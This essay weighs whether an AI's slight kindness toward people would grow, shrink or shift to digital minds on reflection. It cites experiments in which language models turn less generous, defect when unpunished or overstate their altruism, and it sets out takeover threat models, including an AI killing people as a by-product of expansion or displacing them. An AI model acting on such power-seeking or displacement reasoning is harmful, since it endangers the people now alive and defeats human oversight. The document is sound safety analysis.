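Daniel's other desires, such as for a comfortable life, were weak enough that his conviction about birds could compete with them. In some experiments with language models, thinking for longer made the models less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a game in which each of four players can keep their points or put them into a pot that is doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered at once, but only 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half.

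Li and Shirado then tested models from four companies, comparing ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the dictator game, the ordinary models gave away 41–50% on average. The reasoning models gave away an average of 28–42%, which is still at least as much as people give.

This reasoning was about how to do well in a game and was not reflection on values. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o set itself was to ensure its self-interest. A person who gives generously to charity might likewise play Monopoly to win. But the result still counts against the idea that more thinking naturally makes a mildly generous system more generous.

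Newer reasoning models behave less selfishly. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Whether the models cooperated depended mainly on how their partner played and on the partner's reputation. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperation was best for everyone, the models nearly always cooperated. In the last round of the dilemma, when the partner could no longer retaliate, some models kept cooperating and others systematically defected.

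People who could neither reward nor punish a powerful AI would be in the same position as the partner in that last round. Conditional cooperation would not protect them, because it depends on what the other side can do in return. The dictator game is a closer test because the recipient cannot respond.

An AI can also develop rival aims that nobody gave it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes AI agents that could help one another without giving anything up. Some capable models withheld help anyway. The private reasoning of one, OpenAI's o3, contained words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the task had no market and no money. These agents withheld help from other agents, not from people, but if an AI learns to treat help as something to bargain with, that aim may compete with its kindness even when being kind means giving nothing up.

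### Company made of copies

Many effective altruists had friends who approved of their giving. Byrnes traces much of people's good behaviour to the pleasure of thinking that someone we admire thinks well of us. Some people even behave better because they imagine how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. Byrnes worries that this motive may depend on at least a slim chance of getting caught. A very powerful AI could remove that chance, or could brainwash people into admiring it. He tentatively thinks that an AI with such power would still take some kinds of pride in its honesty or helpfulness, but only if developers set it up the right way.

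During training, an AI gets its approval from its developers. Later, many of those it interacts with might be copies of itself. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested how copies of a model affect one another's moral judgements. Six models each rated dilemmas alone, then discussed them for six rounds in groups of two or three copies of the same model. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit more people, every model rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

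Human groups shift in the same direction because they pay more attention to consequences, but the models shifted for different reasons. Some became more impartial and would benefit strangers over people close to them if that did more good, while others just became less concerned about breaking moral rules. Greater impartiality might help a slight concern to grow. Less respect for rules would make an AI more dangerous whatever it cared about, just as it made Bankman-Fried more dangerous to his customers.

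These conversations were short, and the researchers measured ratings on a seven-point scale, not lasting changes in what a model would do. Longer exchanges may change models less than we might expect. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values and talked to one another repeatedly. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters ended up with a different set of values, as did 6.4% of the least stable model's characters. The values may have been firm, or the models may only have kept playing the roles they were given, such as a traditional farmer.

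### Chatbots that recommend malaria nets

In May 2026 a contributor to an effective altruism forum asked ten versions of leading chatbots where they would donate money if they had any. Five based their answers on the movement's principles, and two more drew on its organisations or methods. Eight ranked global health charities first. When he asked which jobs are morally best, seven based their answers on the movement's principles, and seven ranked work on catastrophic risks from AI at or near the top.

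The wording mattered more than he had thought. His mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, asked free versions of three chatbots the question about money in her own words, and their answers showed less of the movement's influence. Another reader told Gemini about taking a son to hospital and wanting to help parents with fewer options, and saw nothing like effective altruism in the replies.

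Most people who write about where to give already have a cause in mind, and many of those who don't are effective altruists. A model that has learned the most common answer to the open question of where to give will therefore sound like an effective altruist. It need not have started with a slight concern and reasoned its way to a larger one, because it could have learned Singer's conclusion directly from his writing. Even if its answer is right, that doesn't show whether the model could have reached it by reasoning.

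A better test would be to train a model on writing that leaves out Singer and everyone he influenced, give it a slight concern for strangers, and see what it concludes after thinking for a long time. The researchers would also have to check what it does with real resources. Keshmirian and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing models' judgements before and after discussion, but those models had presumably been trained on plenty of moral philosophy.

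A model's good answers are also poor evidence of concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, in moral tests generally, a model can answer a dilemma well without the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind the answer. According to *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models rate themselves as 77.5% altruistic but behave altruistically only 65.6% of the time. The many students who called factory farming unethical and then bought meat showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

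Learned views could still matter a great deal. If companies train an AI to act on what it says about malaria nets, it may care a lot about strangers from the start, so reflection wouldn't need to amplify its concern. One commenter who debated this with Byrnes thinks language models learn a better morality from books than ordinary human instinct provides, and would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus than by a person picked at random.

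Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people, but he doesn't expect that to last. He thinks the most powerful AIs will come from a new method that doesn't involve imitation. Even if he is wrong about that, he expects developers to rely more and more on rewarding AIs for results, and competition to favour AIs that are determined and willing to bend rules. If so, the good behaviour of today's chatbots is weak evidence about how the most powerful AIs would behave.

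### Spite and the love of power

The same commenter called the compassion of effective altruists profoundly unnatural, because hardly anyone before the 18th century had thought of extending it so far. Byrnes thinks this goes too far, because effective altruism draws mostly on innate compassion, just as xenophobia draws on another innate force. No movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because nobody has any innate feeling about that. Byrnes says that where people end up is complicated, perhaps with no settled answer, and depends partly on their personality.

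Reflection might therefore enlarge whatever it starts from. Someone replying to Christiano asked why an AI that picked up a trillionth of our kindness would not also pick up a trillionth of our enjoyment of an enemy's suffering or of arbitrary power over others. In the linear model, a weight of 0.001 on humiliating rivals behaves exactly like a weight of 0.001 on care. If the AI finds 1,000 times as much scope for humiliating rivals as it first believed, it puts all its resources into doing so.

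Christiano accepts that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what we want. But he thinks spite is much less likely to arise in an AI than in humans, because it is hard to see what the AI would gain from it during training. The reply suggests that spite could still arise if developers train AIs against one another to make them competitive, or if they try to teach an AI a sense of justice and also give it a desire to punish. Byrnes would leave spiteful drives out of the design, which is easier for someone writing a reward from scratch than for a company whose model is trained on human writing that includes stories about revenge.

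In people, reflection does seem to weaken spite more than kindness. Many who notice spite in themselves wish they had less of it, and someone who gives equal weight to everyone's interests will struggle to justify an exception for enemies. But people also reason their way from a private grudge to a theory about why a whole nation deserves to suffer, and take pride in their consistency. We don't hold them up as examples of what reflection can do. We notice effective altruists partly because most of us admire where their reasoning led, so they are a biased sample of the people who have built on a small feeling by reasoning from it.

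Love of power may be the more serious worry. Power is useful for almost any aim, so an AI that thinks carefully about how to achieve its goals will find reasons to seek power, whether or not it learned from us to enjoy it.

### One mind, many copies

Even among people, reflection rarely turns mild concern into a strong commitment. Suppose one person in 1,000 would give away a large part of their income after hearing the arguments. That would be eight million people, and they could give away their own money without asking anyone else. A society can therefore be much kinder than its typical member, because its kindest members control some of its wealth.

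Unlike a million people, a million copies of a single AI might all share one set of values, in which case either all of them would respond to the arguments or none would. If those values were like those of a person picked at random, there would be a 999 in 1,000 chance that none responded, leaving no generous minority to make up for the rest. Christiano's millionth is a figure for humanity as a whole, so we can't use it to predict what one mind would do if it controlled everything.

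Developers can test thousands of versions of an AI and keep the one that responds best to the argument, which could make a trait that is rare in humans normal in AIs. But they would be selecting for behavior they can observe, so an AI that only sounded moved by it might pass.

Copies of a model can also behave differently from one another. The same model gave away 49.1% as a generous character and 22.1% as a selfish one. A million copies with different instructions might include a generous minority much like the one among humans. But someone would have to write those instructions, and the generous copies would need resources of their own to give away.

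## If an AI's care grew, would the people now alive benefit?

Displacement happens when the reasoning that strengthens a concern also turns it toward a larger object, or one that takes fewer resources to help, so that the original object loses out. Daniel's oiled birds lost their $3 this way. The same might happen to everyone now alive if an AI came to care a great deal about welfare, because it could probably create beings who get far more welfare than we do from the same energy.

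### One person or 120 digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call such beings super-beneficiaries and describe many ways to make them. A digital mind needs no house or doctor, and anyone with the hardware can copy it. Its designers could leave out the boredom that makes human pleasures fade, or give it wishes that are easy to satisfy, like a wish that there be at least fourteen stars. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. If they are wrong, an AI that made the same mistake might replace people with machines that feel nothing.

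In one example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life, so the energy that supports eight billion people would support 960 billion digital minds. If each of those minds is about as happy as a person, an AI that wants the most welfare per unit of energy will choose them over people, unless one person counts for more than 120 digital minds.

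Suppose the AI spends 0.1% of its energy on welfare, and reflection raises this to 50%. That is 500 times as much, but people still get none of it, because the same 120-to-1 comparison favors digital minds. People might do well until the AI can build digital minds. After that, an increase in its care helps them only if the AI cares about them in particular.

Ruth wondered whether it is bad never to be born. An AI might decide that it isn't, and so see no reason to create happy digital minds. But if somebody else created them, their needs would count too. Extra hardware could also let an existing digital mind think thousands of times faster than a human, fitting many more years of experience into each calendar year. So even an AI that cared only about beings who already exist could conclude that energy would do more good running digital minds than keeping people warm.

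People could also lose out under rules that most of us think fair. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds. If digital minds can multiply as fast as someone can build computers, each payment will shrink until it is too small for a human to live on, though still enough for a digital mind.

### The price of sparing everyone

Keeping people alive would take very little of the resources a powerful AI could eventually have. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that it would delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. He estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the resources within the AI's reach, or perhaps a trillionth if the AI kept people only as digital copies. A billionth of $2 million in lifetime earnings is a fifth of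 a cent.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a split in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary people, it may be over 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If the two sides bargained before knowing which would end up in control, both would have good reason to agree to this split.

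But a strict maximiser that already had control would still prefer to give humans nothing, just as Daniel kept his $3. Even if people need only a small share of the resources, they are protected only if the AI has some reason to give them that share that a better use of it cannot override.

### Christiano and Habryka on kindness

In a 2023 reply to Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano used "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of weak agents who already exist. An AI that was kind in this sense could not satisfy its concern by making new minds that were easier to please.

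Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, doubts that this sort of kindness would survive much reflection. In an exchange reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, he says he thinks an AI might have it at roughly human levels of ability. But he expects that as the AI grows more powerful and thinks harder, it will find that "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preferences" are confused ideas. For example, we think of a person as having one continuous stream of consciousness, and that idea will stop working if people can copy themselves and edit their memories.

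Habryka also imagines someone from a pre-modern society who is shocked to learn that we do nothing for the spirits that make the plants grow. We do nothing for them because we stopped believing in them, not because we decided to be harsh. Habryka thinks an AI might look back on its early concern for humans in a similar way. He thinks the idea of kindness may break down in thousands or even millions of ways, so that different minds would reach different conclusions about it. He also thinks that he himself would, more likely than not, end up giving no special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

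The comparison with spirits makes our position look worse than it is. People stopped making offerings because there were no spirits to receive them, but eight billion people would still exist even if an AI found our idea of a preference confused. Habryka's other example, a rat, is closer to our situation. He isn't sure what it means for a rat to want something, and an AI might be just as unsure about us. But someone who can't tell whether a rat wants freedom or comfort can still be fairly sure that it doesn't want to be set on fire. Killing everyone would be bad on almost any account of what people want, so the AI could rule it out without settling which account is right.

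Christiano took Habryka's claim to be about what humans would want if they thought for a very long time, not about AI. He does not believe humans would collectively eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing beings, and he expects most ordinary people to doubt it too. He also called Habryka's end point utilitarian, because it treats existing and possible beings alike, without even a trillionth of resources reserved for those already alive. Habryka rejected the label because he was talking about concepts that stop making sense, and impartiality is only one possible replacement for them.

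Greenblatt, who joined the exchange, thought most people would, on reflection, want to preserve anyone who wished to keep living. He could imagine concluding that his own existence was a poor use of resources, and he would accept being switched off if his wiser self thought it best. But that would be his own choice, and he would probably still want to keep alive the people who chose otherwise.

Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness at the start would steer its reflection towards something it could still recognise as kind. Habryka replied that the process need not horrify the mind going through it, and gave effective altruism as an example. Many effective altruists deeply endorse hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. The reflection that led them there horrifies him, but it did not horrify them. An AI might likewise approve of every step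 towards a view that leaves us out.

### Many ways to care a little

Soares thinks that even a lasting concern for existing people could go badly, because there are many ways to care about what weak agents want. An AI might grant everyone's wishes within a fixed budget, and only those who chose their wishes most carefully would survive. It isn't obvious what such an AI should do for a baby. Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

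Christiano answers that when ordinary people try to help someone and see that the person hates it, they try something else. If a weaker species feared us, we could let it run its own affairs with a trillionth of the universe, without a theory of its deepest wishes. Soares replies that people may agree to each change and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Something like this happened to Alterman with the pond argument, so the worry isn't far-fetched. But an AI that left people alone would not be leading them through a series of changes. By the end, Soares had moved a little towards Christiano's view, and allowed at least a one-in-1,000 chance that an AI would keep people and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them.

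Yudkowsky and Soares give further examples in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might govern us for thousands of years by the values of the 2020s. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might preserve humanity but edit us first, as conservationists might edit the mosquitoes that kill children. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and the examples can't show how likely any of these outcomes is.

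The nematodes would displace us, but in the other two cases the AI would give us plenty of attention, and more care could make things worse. An AI that cared about us very slightly might leave us alone because improving us was not worth the trouble. If it cared a great deal but was mistaken about what was good for us, it would have a strong reason to keep trying to improve us. Byrnes's AI, which might put everyone on a heroin drip, would be similarly mistaken about what is good for us.

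Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the exchange, suggests strict non-intervention as a first approximation to kindness. The AI would set aside a closed world for people, give it some computing power and let it run. The people inside would not have to fear manipulation, but they could still destroy themselves, perhaps by building a dangerous AI of their own.

### What became of the effective altruists' first concerns

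Effective altruists have reflected on their values more than most people, so they offer a small test of this disagreement. Many of those who moved from another cause to the long-term future must once have cared most about children with malaria, and they now give priority to people who may never exist. This looks like what Habryka fears, but most of the change is in whom they help first, and he also expects a change in what it means to help someone. The members who moved from helping people to maximising pleasure are better evidence for his view.

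However, effective altruists still give a great deal to global health, and in the 2024 survey they assigned more than a third of the movement's resources to people in the near term. If an AI started with a similar split and further reflection cut our share by a factor of 100 million, we would still have more than the billionth that Greenblatt thinks we need.

Some people who think the far future matters enormously also refuse to sacrifice the living for it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would like humanity to build minds that surpass it one day, but that killing everyone who gets in the way "sounds like supervillain behavior". MacAskill, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, argues against aiming for any specific utopia because we know too little about what the best future would be. That uncertainty is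 also a good reason not to sacrifice the people now alive to create one.

The evidence so far suggests that reflection often leads people to give those now alive lower priority, but not to stop caring about them. That can be bad for a child with malaria, but when a donor switches from bed nets to AI safety, the child is no worse off than if the donor had never given. If a powerful AI stopped caring about us, we could be much worse off than if nobody had built it. Greenblatt expects that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them as a by-product of its industry, perhaps by boiling the oceans.

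No effective altruist has ever been able to sacrifice the people now alive in exchange for a galaxy, and all of them live under laws against killing. They also need colleagues, donors and friends. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares discusses how people can detect those who don't really care about them, who do less well as a result. A longtermist who proposed letting the world's poor die to free up resources would soon lose their job. It is hard to know how much of the movement's restraint comes from its members' values and how much from having to live among other people. Bankman-Fried had billions of dollars and few controls, and he stole from his customers. This is only one case, but few effective altruists have had similar opportunities.

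Effective altruists are also few and have had only decades to think, whereas Christiano and Habryka disagree about what would happen after much longer reflection. Even people who had reflected for a thousand years would have started from human families and fears, so their conclusions would be better evidence about Christiano's claim, which concerns humans, than about an AI that might have a different starting point.

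### Small but secure

An AI's care could protect people without growing if it were a concern for those who already exist, separate from the AI's concern for welfare in general, and easy to satisfy. Once everyone had a good life and could refuse any help they disliked, this concern would require nothing more, so keeping it would interfere very little with the AI's other aims.

How the AI weighs this concern against its other goals matters as much as whether it has the concern. In a comment on the Redwood Research notes, a reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for its own purposes. It would lose as many points by killing all eight billion people as it would gain from eight million stars, so an AI that could reach only the Sun would leave us alone. Although the commenter thinks an AI is only about 1% likely to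 care in this way, he expects such an AI to slow its expansion for our sake even if it can reach much more. But if the delay put one galaxy of 100 billion stars out of its reach, the AI would lose 100 trillion points by waiting and only eight billion by killing us.

The table compares this with other forms of care.

| What the AI cares about | It can reach one star | It can reach billions of galaxies |
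|---|---|---|
| The most welfare per unit of energy | Digital minds replace people | Digital minds replace people |
| One point for each living person | People survive | People die if sparing them costs a galaxy |
| A fixed share of 0.01% for existing people | People get 0.01% of the star's energy | People get 0.01% of everything |
| A rule against killing people | People survive | People survive |

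Even a small fixed share would give people a lot, since 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The rule against killing guarantees them less, because an AI could obey it and keep everyone in a shelter on a dead planet. But no discovery about the size of the universe weakens either of these commitments, whereas a concern that gives each person one point stops protecting people as soon as the AI finds something big enough to outweigh them.

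A small concern can also fail to protect us because of the AI's circumstances. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay for our sake, and that an AI racing against others might be unable to. Or the AI might never act on the concern, just as people and companies rarely act on their smallest priorities. Another worry in the discussion is that competition will wear away any tiny concern for humans as AIs design their successors. The reply is that an AI spending a millionth of its resources on us would be at almost no disadvantage, so competition would put little pressure on that concern, at least until sheltering us took a larger share of its resources.

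Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He still guesses that a takeover would kill around half of us on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. One reason is that killing many people might help an AI seize power, and a tiny concern for them would not stop it. A strong concern might, so there is some reason to want an AI's care to grow, provided it is care for us.

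The arguments that widened effective altruists' concern were arguments against favouring people who are close in space or time. Giving special protection to the people who are alive when an AI takes control looks like the same kind of favouritism. An AI trained to find these arguments compelling might drop that protection as a bias, much as a donor persuaded by them stops favouring her own town. Developers who want to protect people now alive would need the AI to keep caring about those people even when it couldn't justify doing so impartially, just as an accountant may refuse to steal even to save a child.

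The AI might also find a principled reason to keep its concern for existing humans. Killing someone who wants to live wrongs that person, while failing to create a digital mind may wrong nobody. If the AI isn't sure about this, it could hedge by setting aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of them. Shulman and Bostrom think this is the more plausible response to such uncertainty, but they note that some ways of handling it would give super-beneficiaries everything, even if the AI thought this was unlikely to be best.

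Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating mostly digital minds that want to uphold humans' share and will design their successors to do the same. They point out that people already protect some minorities that are expensive to support, such as the white rhino and the British royal family. But they ask whether it is fair to engineer a mind to consent to this arrangement, and whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal or stronger claims would resemble racial supremacy. These questions would not trouble an AI that cared only about existing people, but an AI whose care had grown to include digital minds would have to take them seriously, and might decide that our 0.01% was unjust.
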